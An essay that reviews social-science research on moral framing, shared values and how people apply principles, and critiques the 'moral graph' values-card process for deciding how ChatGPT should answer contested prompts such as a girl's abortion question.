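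In the HIV dialogue in Colorado, people reached a compromise though their moral views hardly changed. Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) found nearly the reverse in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*: people changed their positions and became less willing to compromise. The researchers wrote messages against two technologies, one that police use to watch for crime and a hiring algorithm. Some participants read moral messages arguing that the technology was harmful, violated people's liberty or treated them unfairly. Others read a nonmoral message arguing that it was expensive and inefficient, and a control group read only a neutral description.

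The table shows effects relative to the control group, in standard deviations. Moral conviction is how much people connected their position to their fundamental beliefs about right and wrong. The asterisk marks a result that could easily be due to chance.

| Technology | Participants | Drop in support after moral message | Drop in support after cost message | Moral conviction after moral message | Moral conviction after cost message |
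|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime surveillance | 2,151 | 0.42 to 0.44 | 0.43 | +0.16 to +0.24 | −0.10* |
| Hiring algorithm | 1,590 | 0.44 | 0.46 | +0.22 | −0.15 |
| Hiring algorithm | 1,015 | 0.78 | 0.67 | +0.55 | −0.20 |

Both kinds of message were about equally persuasive. But the moral messages made people see the issue as more of a moral one, while the message about cost made them see it as less of one. In the two experiments that asked about emotions, readers of the moral messages also reported more anger and disgust, which may partly explain why they saw the issue in more moral terms.

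The first experiment also tested moral reframing. Kodapanakkal and colleagues had predicted that people who based their views on harm would respond most to the harm message, and people who based them on liberty to the liberty message, but they found no such pattern.

Only the last experiment measured compromise. One question described two candidates for mayor who both agreed with the participant about the algorithm. The first candidate would vote against any proposal that didn't fit this position, and the second would make concessions in return for gains elsewhere. People who had read the moral message liked the uncompromising candidate 0.22 standard deviations more than the control group did, and 0.16 more than readers of the cost message did. Their answers about working with an uncompromising manager differed in the same direction, but less clearly.

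Participants also played a game for real money with somebody who took the opposite side. Each player chose one of six policies, ranging from full use of the algorithm to none, and they reached a deal only if both chose the same one. The closer the policy was to what a player wanted, the more that player earned. Readers of the moral message conceded 0.16 standard deviations less than the control group, which is a small effect. If scores in the two groups followed bell curves, a random member of the control group would concede more than a random reader of the moral message about 55 percent of the time.

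Although the cost message weakened people's moral conviction, it didn't make them more generous in the game. Kodapanakkal and colleagues had expected it to increase willingness to compromise, but on most of their measures it didn't. Their results give a reason to avoid moralizing a dispute, but they don't show that talking about costs helps people reach agreement.

The contrast between the two kinds of message resembles Fisher and Ury's distinction between interests and positions. People who think a hiring algorithm costs too much can compromise with its supporters by buying a cheaper one. Someone who thinks it wrongs job applicants may see a smaller version as less wrong, but still wrong. Similarly, a person who regards abortion as murder won't accept it in exchange for better terms on something else. Treating the girl's question as a conflict between interests would make it easier to negotiate,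 but he would say that this misdescribes what is at stake.

These findings may not apply to the moral graph, for two reasons. First, Kodapanakkal and colleagues point out that people think about hiring algorithms less often than abortion, and they leave open whether more political issues work the same way. Many people's convictions about abortion may already be so strong that a moral message can't add much. Second, the messages were accusations, with words such as "immoral" and "harmful," whereas the moral graph's chatbot asks people what they find worth attending to. People may not get angry when asked about a time they got good advice. To settle the matter, researchers could interview half the participants about their values and then ask everyone to bargain over what the chatbot should tell the girl.

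### When a value decides whom people trust

Values also affect how people feel about those who disagree with them. Jung and Clifford (2024), in *Varieties of Values*, surveyed 863 Americans from a representative panel about 21 values, from care and fairness to power and pleasure. They asked respondents whether they agreed with statements of these values and, on a scale from 1 to 5, how far their answers reflected fundamental beliefs about right and wrong.

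People who endorsed care gave it an average of 4.25, the highest score, and fairness averaged 4.18. Loyalty, authority and sanctity scored between 3.5 and 3.9. Values that mainly concern a person's own life, such as power, excitement and achievement, scored lowest, at around 3. Liberals and conservatives gave similar answers, and their averages correlated at 0.77 across the 21 values. So besides sharing many values, they largely agree about which values are moral.

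Each participant then read about six imaginary people, with details such as age, religion, job and party. Every description also included whether the person agreed with one of the statements the participant had just judged. Participants rated how much they liked each person, how happy they would be to have the person as a neighbor, and how comfortable they would feel letting the person look after their house.

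On a scale from 0 to 1 that combined the three ratings, disagreeing about a value cost the imaginary person 0.11. Belonging to the other party instead of the participant's own cost 0.09. The penalty depended heavily on how moral the participant considered the value:

| Rating | Penalty when the value was least moral | Penalty when the value was most moral |
|---|---|---|
| General liking | 0.09 | 0.16 |
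| Welcome as a neighbor | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Trusted with the house | 0.03 | 0.13 |

People will let someone with different ambitions water their plants, but they are wary of someone who seems not to care about fairness. Jung and Clifford's explanation is that moral values such as care and fairness help people cooperate, so anyone who rejects them could be a threat, whereas a neighbor's love of excitement is more like a matter of taste.

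Disagreement therefore does the most damage when it concerns the values that opponents are most likely to share. This could help or hurt the moral graph. A Republican who learns that a Democrat also cares about the girl's wellbeing has one less reason to distrust the Democrat. But if he takes her support for abortion rights as proof that she doesn't really care about the vulnerable, that gives him a better reason to distrust her than her party affiliation does.

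The experiment can't show which is more common, because its imaginary people were unlike most real opponents. They rejected statements such as one about the importance of never acting unfairly, whereas real Republicans and Democrats usually agree with such a statement and accuse each other of acting unfairly. No participant met a person who shared their value but drew the opposite conclusion from it, which the moral graph's designers think is the typical situation.

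The moral graph's participants may have been in that situation, and about three quarters of them gained respect for the others. Respect could matter a great deal to whether opponents accept the chatbot's behavior. A man who trusts the people on the other side might tolerate a reply he would never have written, as citizens tolerate laws they voted against. Testing this would take a separate experiment in which people who had gained respect for their opponents read a reply that went against their own views and decided whether they could accept it.

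## Studies of words that people endorse together and apply differently

In the 1950s, political theorists commonly held that a democracy can survive only if its citizens agree on basic principles. Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, pointed out that the theorists had little evidence about what citizens actually agreed on. They interviewed one percent of the registered voters in two university towns, Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Almost everyone endorsed the wording of the principles, but there was no consensus on what the principles required.

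### Agreement on democracy, disagreement on who may be mayor

The voters first heard five general statements, including that democracy is the best form of government and that the minority should be free to criticize majority decisions. Between 94.7 and 98.0 percent agreed with each one. They then heard ten statements about particular cases, chosen so that anyone who accepted the principles could deduce the democratic answer. None of the ten reached 90 percent agreement in either town. On six of them, both towns were closer to an even split than to unanimity. The table pairs three of the cases with the principles they tested.

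| Principle | Case | Who agreed with the statement about the case |
|---|---|---|
| Every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy | Only taxpayers should vote in a city referendum on tax-supported projects | 75.8% of highly educated voters in Ann Arbor, 81.5% in Tallahassee |
| A minority should be free to seek majority support | A Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor | 42.0% of voters in Tallahassee |
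| Majority vote should decide who holds office | People should stop a legally elected Communist mayor from taking office | A majority in both towns |

In the taxpayer case, most people gave the same answer, and it conflicted with the principle. They seem to have shared an exception that the principle didn't mention. An AI that took the principle literally would let everyone vote in the referendum, which most of the people who endorsed the principle would not want.

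One objection is that respondents understood the questions differently. Prothro and Grigg accepted that this affected the results. They inferred that people who would silence a Communist were reacting to Communism and did not oppose free speech in general. That is probably true, but a right to speak matters most for speakers whom people dislike, so support for free speech in general is weak evidence of how people will treat those speakers.

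Some people say yes to whatever an interviewer reads out, which may also have exaggerated the gap between principles and cases. Agreeing was the democratic answer to all five principles but to only four of the ten cases, so these people would have looked democratic on the principles and undemocratic on most of the cases. This can't explain all of the gap, because majorities in both towns denied that a doctors' association has a right to encourage its members to vote as a bloc, even though agreeing was the democratic answer.

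Party made almost no difference to voters' answers. Education mattered most, with highly educated voters giving more democratic answers in every case. So each party contained people who would apply the same principle in opposite ways.

Prothro and Grigg counted only near unanimity as consensus. McClosky (1964), in *Consensus and Ideology in American Politics*, used a lower threshold of 75 percent, midway between a bare majority and unanimity, according to a passage quoted in *Toward an Operational Definition of Consensus*. The six most divisive cases in Ann Arbor and Tallahassee would still fall short of that threshold. McClosky also assumed that general statements attract more support than their applications, and that politically articulate people agree more than others do, though not perfectly.

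### Racial equality in principle and in policy

White Americans accept racial equality as an ideal but reject measures meant to achieve it, which researchers call the principle-implementation gap. Dixon, Durrheim and Thomae (2017) reviewed the research in *The principle-implementation gap in attitudes towards racial inequality* and drew on their own work in South Africa to argue for looking beyond White Americans. *Intergroup Contact and Attitudes Toward the Principle and Practice of Racial Equality*, a telephone survey of 1,917 Black and White South Africans, also identified a core of White resistance to policies meant to achieve racial equality.

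The gap can come from differences in meaning, factual beliefs or personal interest. Suppose one person takes racial equality to mean that a university should ignore applicants' race, and another takes it to mean that the university should make up for having excluded Black students in the past. They agree only on the term. A third person might share the second one's ideal but believe that preferential admissions harm the students they are supposed to help, which is a disagreement about facts. A fourth might agree with the second about both the ideal and the facts but not want his own daughter to lose her place. More precise wording would expose the disagreement between the first two people, but it wouldn't change the mind of the third or the fourth.

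According to Dixon and colleagues, explanations based on prejudice have become dominant. They would also like researchers to study how ordinary people explain and justify the gap, which would help to separate these cases. The usual measurements can't separate them. For example, *Principle-Policy and Principle-Personal Gaps in Americans' Diversity Attitudes* compares people's support for diversity in principle with their support for policies to promote it, using scales with the same range. The difference between the two scores is the size of the gap, but two people with the same difference may have opposite reasons for it.

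### The acts that a value brings to mind

Psychologists call the concrete acts that people associate with a value its instantiations. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, give an example from earlier research. People in Turkey valued equality as much as people in other European countries did, but they supported gender equality less. In most of those countries, people who cared more about equality in the abstract also tended to care more about gender equality, but in Turkey the relationship was slightly negative.

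Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people in Brazil, India and Britain, most of them students, to describe situations in which particular values mattered. Each person considered 4 of 23 values, so about 35 people in each country described each value. The researchers reasoned that if people in a country understood a value in the same way, the same examples would keep coming up, but this rarely happened. Only seven examples in Brazil, seven in Britain and none in India came from at least half of the people who considered the value. The only such example for equality was "equal opportunities for all," in Brazil, which is barely more specific than the word "equality" itself.

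In a second study, the researchers reversed the task. They gave 677 students in Brazil and Britain descriptions of acts, such as putting rubbish in a recycling bin, and asked which of six values each act promoted. For 86 of 137 acts, students in both countries clearly favored the value the researchers had in mind. When examples were typical only of the other country, Brazilians correctly matched 34 of the 46 British ones, and Britons 37 of the 56 Brazilian ones. The two groups differed sharply on a few acts. For "living your own life and not following the crowd," 83 percent of the British students chose freedom, while 84 percent of the Brazilians chose self-discipline.

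People may accept an example they would never have thought of. Someone told that the chatbot should help the girl find a wiser person to talk to may first think of a pastor, but agree on reflection that a counselor at a clinic would also qualify. A researcher who asked people only for their own examples would underestimate how much they agree beyond the wording.

However, the matching task was much easier than settling a political dispute. Few people object to recycling. The students also only had to say which value an act promotes, not whether the value requires it. An atheist could correctly match "talking to your pastor" with respect for tradition and still not want the chatbot to suggest it.

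### How many concepts one word can hide

People may also fail to notice that others use a word differently. Marti, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), using the names of common animals and American politicians. They gave each of 1,799 people one name and 36 pairs of other names, and asked which of each pair was more similar to it, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. They asked each question twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88 percent of cases, so they weren't guessing.

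A statistical model then sorted people into groups with similar patterns of answers, adding a group only if doing so improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. With about 100 people per name, it produced 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two randomly chosen people belonged to the same group was 14 to 70 percent for animals and 13 to 33 percent for politicians. In a second experiment, 1,000 people said whether each of 105 adjectives applied to an animal or politician, and the model again produced several groups for each name. Most people agreed that seals are slippery, but they were divided on whether seals are graceful.

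Marti and colleagues call these groups different concepts, which is a loose use of the word. People who disagree about whether a seal is graceful would still point to the same animal. They also report that agreement between people averaged 50 percent and ranged from 33 to 62 percent. These can't be simple rates of agreement, because on a question with two answers, two random people agree at least about half the time however opinion divides. The experiments didn't include any value words, which have much less clear boundaries than "seal" does.

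On each similarity question, participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer as they did. They usually guessed about two thirds, even for answers that hardly anyone shared, and guessed higher only when agreement was very high. If people make the same mistake about values, a man who endorses "help her find someone wiser" will assume that most others who endorse it have the same kind of adviser in mind, and will see no reason to ask them.

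### Whether partisans mean different things

Newer research has looked for differences in meaning between political camps, with mixed results. For *When Words Divide*, Yitzchak, Lavie and Rabinovich (2026) collected almost 5 million posts and comments from two left-leaning and two right-leaning Reddit forums. They used software to represent each word by the words that usually appear near it, then measured how far apart the two sides' representations were in 11 periods from 2008 to 2023. Of 850 political words, 119 grew further apart, 5 grew closer and 566 showed no clear trend. The rest were too rare to analyze. "Lockdown" was among the words that the two sides used most differently. Its closest matches on the right included "draconian" and "curfews," while those on the left included "airborne" and "hospitalizations."

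This is good evidence that the two sides talk about lockdowns differently, but they may still agree on what a lockdown is. One side complained about the restrictions and the other worried about the virus. Both would probably have called the same stay-at-home order a lockdown.

Measurements of this kind can also mislead when one side rarely uses a word. *Frankly Speaking* (2026) analyzes how members of Congress use 16 terms related to elections. Democrats' use of "illegal" appears to change enormously, but Republicans use the word seven times as often, so the Democratic result depends on much less text. Across all 16 terms, the two parties' usage shifted by almost the same amount.

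In *Exploring the Cognitive Diversity of Political Concepts* (2025), Altunyan and Edelman had 476 Americans rate, for example, how important free speech is to freedom, or equality to justice. (This is Shimon Edelman, a psychologist at Cornell, not Joe Edelman of the moral graph.) Sorting participants by their moral concerns produced two groups, and adding their ratings for freedom, justice and authority raised the number only to three. This counts somewhat against the idea that political camps attach very different meanings to these words. But the survey covered only three associations for each word, from a list that ChatGPT had generated. Equality is also itself an abstraction, so two people could agree that it matters to justice and still disagree about whether a particular tax is just.

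PsyPost's *Americans broadly agree on what's woke, but partisan cues still shape perceptions* describes a study that came closer to testing how people apply a political term. The researchers used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge descriptions whose details vary at random. Democrats and Republicans broadly agreed about what counted as woke, although partisan cues affected their answers. The word began as praise among Black civil rights activists, and the political right now uses it as an insult. Opponents can therefore agree on what a word describes while disagreeing about whether what it describes is good.

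"Freedom" and "fairness" may work in the opposite way to "woke". Nearly everyone uses them as praise, so each side has a reason to claim them for its own policies, as the rival fans in Gallie's bowling game claim the title of champions. The research on "woke" is therefore a better guide to how to test value words than to what the tests would find.

### Why cases sometimes unite people and sometimes divide them

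Prothro and Grigg found much more agreement on principles than on cases. Blumenau and Lauderdale found the reverse when they had liberals and conservatives compare moral principles and everyday wrongs. The researchers asked different questions and measured agreement differently, which can explain most of this apparent contradiction.

The voters in Ann Arbor and Tallahassee could endorse both majority rule and minority rights without giving anything up. Blumenau and Lauderdale's respondents had to choose between principles, and choosing between fairness and respect for authority is a little like saying which political side a person is on. This probably explains some of the conflict over principles in their study. But ranking doesn't always divide people, because the same respondents also ranked the everyday wrongs and mostly agreed. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers could give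 the same list of principles to two random groups, then ask one group whether they endorse each principle and ask the other to rank them.

The cases also differed in how political they were. Prothro and Grigg asked about Communists during the Cold War and about Black candidates in a segregated South, while Blumenau and Lauderdale asked about everyday wrongs that didn't involve politics. Voelkel and Brandt found experimental evidence that this matters. Liberals and conservatives condemned unkind acts about equally when the descriptions didn't mention anyone's politics, and disagreed only when the descriptions mentioned liberals or conservatives.

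But politics can't be the whole explanation, because the voters in 1960 were also divided over whether only well-informed people should vote in a referendum, a question that doesn't mention an unpopular group. Several of Prothro and Grigg's cases set a democratic principle against something else that people cared about, such as keeping Communists out of power or letting the people who pay for a project decide on it. The everyday wrongs, such as leaving a dog out in the rain, involved no competing principle, so people could condemn them without weighing anything.

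Finally, the studies measured different kinds of agreement. Prothro and Grigg counted how many individuals gave the same answer, while Blumenau and Lauderdale compared the overall rankings of the left and the right. If half of Democrats and half of Republicans would let a Communist speak, individuals disagree as much as possible, but the parties do not differ. Something like this may have happened in the 1960 study, where answers hardly differed by party. However, both parties then included many liberals and many conservatives, so the similarity between them is weak evidence about ideological opponents.

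On this account, people agree most easily about cases that involve one obvious wrong and are not political. The question from the girl considering an abortion is highly political and sets one value against another, so Prothro and Grigg's cases are probably a better guide to it than the case of the dog.

### Testing agreement on cases nobody has seen

These studies suggest a way to test whether people who endorse the same value also agree on how to apply it. Researchers would ask them to apply the value to cases they had not seen when they endorsed it, and then measure how often political opponents reach the same judgment.

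Suppose liberals and conservatives all endorse helping the girl find someone wiser to talk to. They then read a new conversation where she says she is afraid her pastor will tell her parents. Reply A suggests a counselor at a clinic, and reply B suggests a different pastor. Each person chooses the reply they think fits the value better. The table shows three possible results and, for each, the chance that two randomly chosen people make the same choice.

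| Result | Liberals choosing A | Conservatives choosing A | Two people on the same side agree | Two opponents agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real convergence | 90% | 90% | 82% | 82% |
| Each side has its own meaning | 90% | 10% | 82% | 18% |
| The words guide nobody | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, two opponents agree if both choose A (0.9 × 0.9) or both choose B (0.1 × 0.1), for a total of 82 percent. In the second row, they agree only if one of them departs from their own side. The third row is easy to misread because liberals and conservatives give the same answers on average, even though the value doesn't help anyone choose a reply.

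Even the first result could be misleading if the case was easy. Some people should therefore choose between the replies without reading the value. If they agree just as often, the shared words added nothing. Researchers should also repeat some questions, as Marti and colleagues did, to find out how much of the disagreement comes from carelessness. People from both sides should write the cases, since a designer who hopes for agreement may unconsciously avoid the difficult ones.

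It would also help to ask people separately which reply fits the value and which one they want. Most of the educated voters in 1960 wanted a referendum limited to taxpayers, despite the principle of equal influence. If they had seen the conflict, they might have admitted that the principle required letting everyone vote and asked for an exception. A company could write such an exception into its instructions, but only if it knew people wanted one.

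Passing the test on twenty cases wouldn't guarantee agreement on another, since Gallie may be right that a contested concept can always produce new disputes. It would still be much better evidence than endorsement alone, and a company could learn from a failure which kinds of conversation its chatbot would handle in a way that one side rejects.

People may also tolerate things that they say should not be allowed. In Tallahassee, 42 percent of voters said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. Yet a Black candidate had campaigned for the office only a few months earlier, and white residents had made no effort to stop him. Prothro and Grigg thought that many people with undemocratic opinions were too apathetic to act on them. A chatbot's users may likewise find it too much trouble to complain about a reply that they think violates a shared value.

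## Whether the values cards record agreement or hide disagreement

Klingefjord and colleagues, who designed the moral graph, created the values card to keep people from endorsing the same word while meaning different things by it. They reject one-word values such as "freedom" because nobody can use them to judge a chatbot's reply. They make the same complaint about Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic in which members of the public voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. The popular statements included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing." Two people could vote for the second statement and still want opposite replies to hard questions.

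The list on each card is supposed to prevent people from endorsing the same word while meaning different things by it. "Epistemic Humility," one of several cards for honesty, includes the item "CLARITY that comes from carefully distinguishing facts vs. speculations." In a talk on research done with colleagues, Klingefjord told the audience to ignore a card's title and summary, which a language model generates, and to look at the list. The cards are an improvement on single words because anyone can check whether a reply separates facts from speculation, and a person who meant something else by honesty would see that this card doesn't describe it.

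The rules for merging cards are also strict. Two cards are merged only if people who followed them would attend to exactly the same things, each author would feel that the other's card fully captured what they care about, and the cards are about equally detailed. Both authors must also be willing to call any remaining difference an oversight and correct it. A language model applied these rules, and 95 percent of participants later said their merged card represented them well.

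Klingefjord and colleagues compared their moral graph process with two consultations modeled on Anthropic's project, each with 300 Americans. One consultation used the abortion prompt. Participants in the moral graph trial gave more favorable answers on every survey question the designers considered relevant to legitimacy. People evidently find an interview a better way to express themselves than voting on strangers' comments.

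However, people who attend to the same things can still reach opposite conclusions. Before the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute proposed treating cards as identical if they would lead to the same choices, but none of the four rules in the later paper mentions choices. Two Christians might both attend to whether an action fits their religious beliefs, but one belongs to a church that forbids abortion and the other to a church that leaves the decision to the woman. Under the paper's rules they could share a card, though they would give the girl different advice.

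### From "murder" to "Religious Adherence"

The paper includes one complete interview, with the participant who told the chatbot that abortion is murder. She is an extreme case, since software rated her opening message the most ideological of all replies to the abortion prompt. But the process has to represent people like her to settle political disputes.

She also wrote in her first message that life is sacred to God and that the baby has a soul. The chatbot replied that she seemed to value life as sacred and to believe in following religious teachings, and asked for a personal story. She instead argued that the commandment against killing has no exemption for babies, although people in ancient times knew how to abort them.

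The chatbot asked again for a difficult decision in which her faith had guided her. She described a time when it hadn't. In college she once thought she was pregnant, and she would have had an abortion if she had been, although she was already a Christian, because she was "more concerned about myself." Since then she had matured in her faith and stopped being pro-choice. The chatbot responded that part of what she valued was "the process of maturation and reflection." But she had described arriving at a particular conclusion, and nothing she wrote suggests that she would have valued the process if it had led her to the opposite one.

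When the chatbot asked what stood out when she reflected, she said she now thinks about how others would feel instead of only about herself. The chatbot never asked who the others were. Given her first message, she may well have meant the baby. She added that the Bible gives guidance for almost any circumstance, and the chatbot asked whether consulting it made her more confident and more aligned with her values. She said yes to both.

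It then presented a card called "Religious Adherence," which began, "ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs." The card's list included actions that align with those beliefs and the consequences of not adhering to them. She answered, "Yes exactly. As long as the person is a Christian." Encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to keep their faith would violate her own, because she believes other religions are false.

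The chatbot told her that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide ChatGPT's conversations with everyone, and asked if she was satisfied with it. She said no. When it explained again that the card concerned ChatGPT's interactions with her specifically, she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians," and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

That assurance was misleading. Her card went into a graph that the Meaning Alignment Institute says is meant to produce one model that works for Republicans, Democrats and people of every culture. The girl in the prompt is a Christian, so applying the card to her would be what the participant wished. But the card refers to "the user," and the designers want their cards to carry over to people and situations that nobody discussed.

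Her card then ended up in the religious part of the graph, where "Faith-anchored personal growth" won. The table compares what she said with the two cards.

| What she said | "Religious Adherence" | "Faith-anchored personal growth," as the designers describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion is murder | Absent | Absent |
| The Bible tells Christians what to do | The user's religious beliefs guide the user's decisions | The user has a personal relationship with faith |
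| Encourage only Christians to keep their faith | Absent | Absent |
| She matured in her faith and stopped being pro-choice | Absent | Growth in faith, in no stated direction |

She did agree that ChatGPT should help Christians live by their religion, and she cares about this for its own sake. Many people who support abortion rights could agree as well, since a chatbot can help a religious user think in religious terms without telling the user what to conclude. But the claim that made her oppose abortion had been dropped before anyone else could vote on it. The paper presents the winning card as even less ideological and doesn't report whether she thought it wiser than her own.

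### Why the objection disappeared

The designers could reply that the interview worked as they intended. *Check List for Values Cards*, a guide to writing cards, tells the writer to make sure that a value "isn't an internalized norm." The commandment "Thou shalt not kill" would fail that check because the participant sees it as a rule everyone must obey, not just a way of living she finds meaningful. On this view, her opposition to abortion was never a value, so the card didn't leave one out.

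But most of her objection could have fit the card format. A card might have listed "SIGNS that someone who can't speak for himself is in danger" and "WAYS to protect him that also help his mother." Many people consider looking out for the helpless part of living well, as the designers' definition requires. Supporters of abortion rights might have refused to call such a card wise for this prompt, or called another one wiser, and the graph would then have recorded a disagreement about the fetus instead of an agreement about faith.

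The Meaning Alignment Institute foresaw part of this problem. In the post that introduced the project, it warned under the heading "Leading the Witness" that the chatbot might give people cards that don't represent their true position, or even plant values that serve whoever runs the system. It also acknowledged that the process makes discussion less contentious by "limiting the vocabulary and scope of debates." *Our Tech*, a page about the software behind the cards, responds to the worry about planted values by saying that the interviewer double-checks that it isn't putting values in people's minds or settling for values that merely sound good.

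The transcript supports this only in part. The chatbot asked her three times whether the card was right, which is more than most surveys do. But when she stated her condition, the chatbot explained it away and didn't change the card.

Some of the blandness is deliberate. According to the introductory post, the language model words the cards so that people with different ideologies can embrace the same one. In the post's example, if someone offers "white supremacy" as a value, the interviewer looks for a more relatable motive, such as "protecting my community," that the person will accept as what he really cares about. Millions of people want to protect their communities, and most would be appalled to share a card with him. His motive may be sincere, and drawing it out might do some good. But if he and a Black neighbor endorsed the same card, a chatbot trying to follow it would still have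 to decide whom the community includes.

### Two replies under one card

Whether a card guides a chatbot can be checked by writing opposed replies and seeing if it permits both. Here are two replies to the Christian girl that consider her relationship with her faith and her conscience, as "Faith-anchored personal growth" asks:

- **Reply A:** "You're asking because your faith matters to you, and your conscience may be telling you something important. Many Christians believe that the life inside you is already precious to God. Pray about it, and talk to your pastor before you do anything. There are people who will help you if you have this baby."
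- **Reply B:** "You're asking because your faith matters to you, and your relationship with God is your own. Many Christians have ended a pregnancy with a clear conscience. Pray about it, and talk to a chaplain who has supported women in your position. A clinic can explain your options this week."

Both replies take her faith and conscience seriously, and both suggest talking to someone with more life experience, which participants also proposed considering. Yet an opponent of abortion would probably be content with reply A and angry about reply B, and many supporters of abortion rights would feel the reverse. The card does exclude a reply that calls her a murderer, which would leave little room for her conscience, and one that tells her to forget her church, which would ignore her faith. It therefore settles much of how ChatGPT should speak to her, but not which way it should lean on abortion.

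The designers could answer that a model would consult other cards too. Participants also suggested encouraging the girl to make her own choice "without imposing any other agenda." That consideration counts against both replies and favors a third, in which ChatGPT asks her what she believes and what she is afraid of. The designers would have a good point, because several cards together can rule out more replies than any one card can. But the woman in the interview would probably reject the consideration that rules out the most replies, because her agenda is to prevent what she regards as a killing.

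When the cards leave a choice open, the language model's reply depends on tendencies it picked up in training. This weakens one of the main advantages that Klingefjord and colleagues claim for the moral graph, which is that users would be able to look "under the hood" of any reply and trace it to values that the public endorsed. Replies A and B would both trace to "Faith-anchored personal growth," so the trace wouldn't explain why a user received one rather than the other.

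### Cards that people chose for every prompt

During the trial, the designers tested whether the cards apply beyond the prompts they came from. They showed each participant some cards from the participant's chosen prompt, mixed with cards other people had written for the other two prompts. Participants picked the ones they thought would be wise to apply. They chose 38.2 percent of the cards from their own prompt and 38.3 percent of those from the others.

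Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalize. Someone asked about the January 6 weapons may say that ChatGPT should help people think critically, which is also a good way to respond to a pregnant girl. Values often carry over between situations in ordinary life, where a patient doctor is usually also a patient father.

The same numbers could also mean that the cards apply well to new cases because they are too generic to belong to any prompt. If a card about riot weapons suits the abortion prompt as well as a card about abortion does, the abortion card may contain very little about abortion.

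The way the software chose cards makes both readings harder to defend. It took the 12 cards with the most votes per viewing and the 12 newest, ranked them by similarity to the participant's own card, and showed the top six. A participant who had written about faith therefore saw whichever of these cards most resembled hers, wherever they came from. It isn't surprising that similar cards got votes at similar rates. The test didn't measure whether she would have chosen a typical card about homework.

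An average can also hide large differences between cards. Suppose people with the abortion prompt chose one card from another prompt 70 percent of the time and a second 6 percent of the time. The average would be 38 percent, and participants would clearly be distinguishing cards that suit the prompt from cards that don't. If they had chosen each card 38 percent of the time, the average would be the same, but they might not be distinguishing at all. Vote rates for each card on each prompt would show which happened.

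A card can give precise advice that applies to any topic. The advice in "Honest Exchange," one of the honesty cards, is to notice how your words could be misinterpreted, which is clear guidance for any conversation. The generic reading therefore goes too far if it means that the cards have no specific content. But the cards are precise mostly about how to talk to somebody, and opponents on abortion can agree on much of that.

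The paper also mentions that the designers can tune how specific the cards are so that they apply to new situations. The amount of agreement in the graph therefore depends partly on this setting. An interviewer that kept asking "Who are the others?" and "Wiser in what way?" would produce narrower cards, and fewer people would share them.

### Stories that run in one direction

Even a precise card wins only if participants judge that people become wiser by adopting it, and those judgments depended on stories GPT-4 wrote. The designers instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom.

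In the story about moving from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity," the narrator used to force himself to stick to routines and often felt exhausted and uninspired. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy excited him, and he spent hours learning about it without needing discipline. The story includes only the drawbacks of discipline and the benefits of curiosity. It is also about an adult's hobby, whereas the prompt was about a ten-year-old who spends all his time at his computer and may already be more curious than his father would like.

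A story in the opposite direction is easy to write. The narrator used to follow his curiosity from astronomy to the guitar to Japanese, and never got good at any of them. A friend persuaded him to practice the guitar for twenty minutes every evening, whether or not he felt like it. After a year he could play with other people, and he found the instrument more interesting than before. Many participants would probably say he had become wiser too.

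If GPT-4 could write an equally persuasive story for the reverse move, a vote for the first story is weak evidence of which value is wiser. Suppose 80 percent of readers approve of the move from discipline to curiosity. If only 20 percent of a similar group approve of the reverse move, participants do prefer curiosity. If 75 percent approve, most of the apparent agreement came from the storytelling. Republicans and Democrats could even agree about every story in the graph just because GPT-4 writes persuasively for both.

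Participants rarely disagreed about the direction of a link, even though they saw the cards beside the story and were free to say that the person hadn't become wiser. This partly supports the designers, but participants would also rarely disagree if nearly every story was persuasive. The institute's 2023 report dropped two links as contentious and calls them "bidirectional," so some pairs may have received votes both ways. Neither publication describes a systematic comparison of each story with its reverse.

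Klingefjord and colleagues list this as a limitation. They write that more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway participants, and they suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones from participants' interviews. Real stories would be more authentic, but they wouldn't all support the same view. The woman in the interview has a real transition story, about a selfish college student who matured in her faith and came to oppose abortion. Other women could tell true stories about growing up in a strict church and learning to trust their own judgment.

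In its 2023 report, the Meaning Alignment Institute considers whether a superintelligent AI could someday add new values to the graph for people to check. One condition is that the moral reasoning be hard to counterfeit, so that the AI can't write something that "sounds good" for an arbitrary change of values. The same condition should apply to GPT-4, which was already writing the reasoning in 2023, but nobody has shown that GPT-4 met it.

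A reader who commented on the introductory post raised a more basic doubt, asking whether large public processes have ever been shown to produce wisdom. The reader feared that the project would only move power from AI companies to a crowd that is no more trustworthy, and wanted "wise elders" to run it. The post partly answers this by predicting that ordinary people will recognize a wise card when they read one, such as the card of a doctor with an exceptional bedside manner or of a pastor who is good at consoling children. This is plausible for bedside manner, but abortion raises the same difficulty again, because each side has its own elders and a well-written story could make either side's look wise.

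### Asking about the chatbot instead of the abortion

Participants in the process are asked what ChatGPT should consider, never what the girl should do. Their agreement therefore comes partly from changing the question, which may have resolved the dispute or merely avoided it.

The best case for the new question is that a company has to answer it. OpenAI decides how its software talks to people who ask about abortion, not whether abortion is wrong or legal. People who disagree about abortion may still agree on how the software should talk, as they do about some human professions. A hospital can employ nurses with opposite views of abortion and expect all of them to be gentle with a frightened patient, tell her the truth and not lecture her. Klingefjord and colleagues also point out that the right values for an AI may differ from the right values for a person in the same situation. Someone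 who would want a friend to beg the girl to keep the baby might not want a machine to do it.

This argument is strong, and it fits the institute's claim, which was about values for ChatGPT, not about abortion itself. The homework prompt is the best example of the method. A father who starts by demanding obedience and ends up wanting ChatGPT to consider his son's interests has changed what he wants from the chatbot, and will probably get more useful advice.

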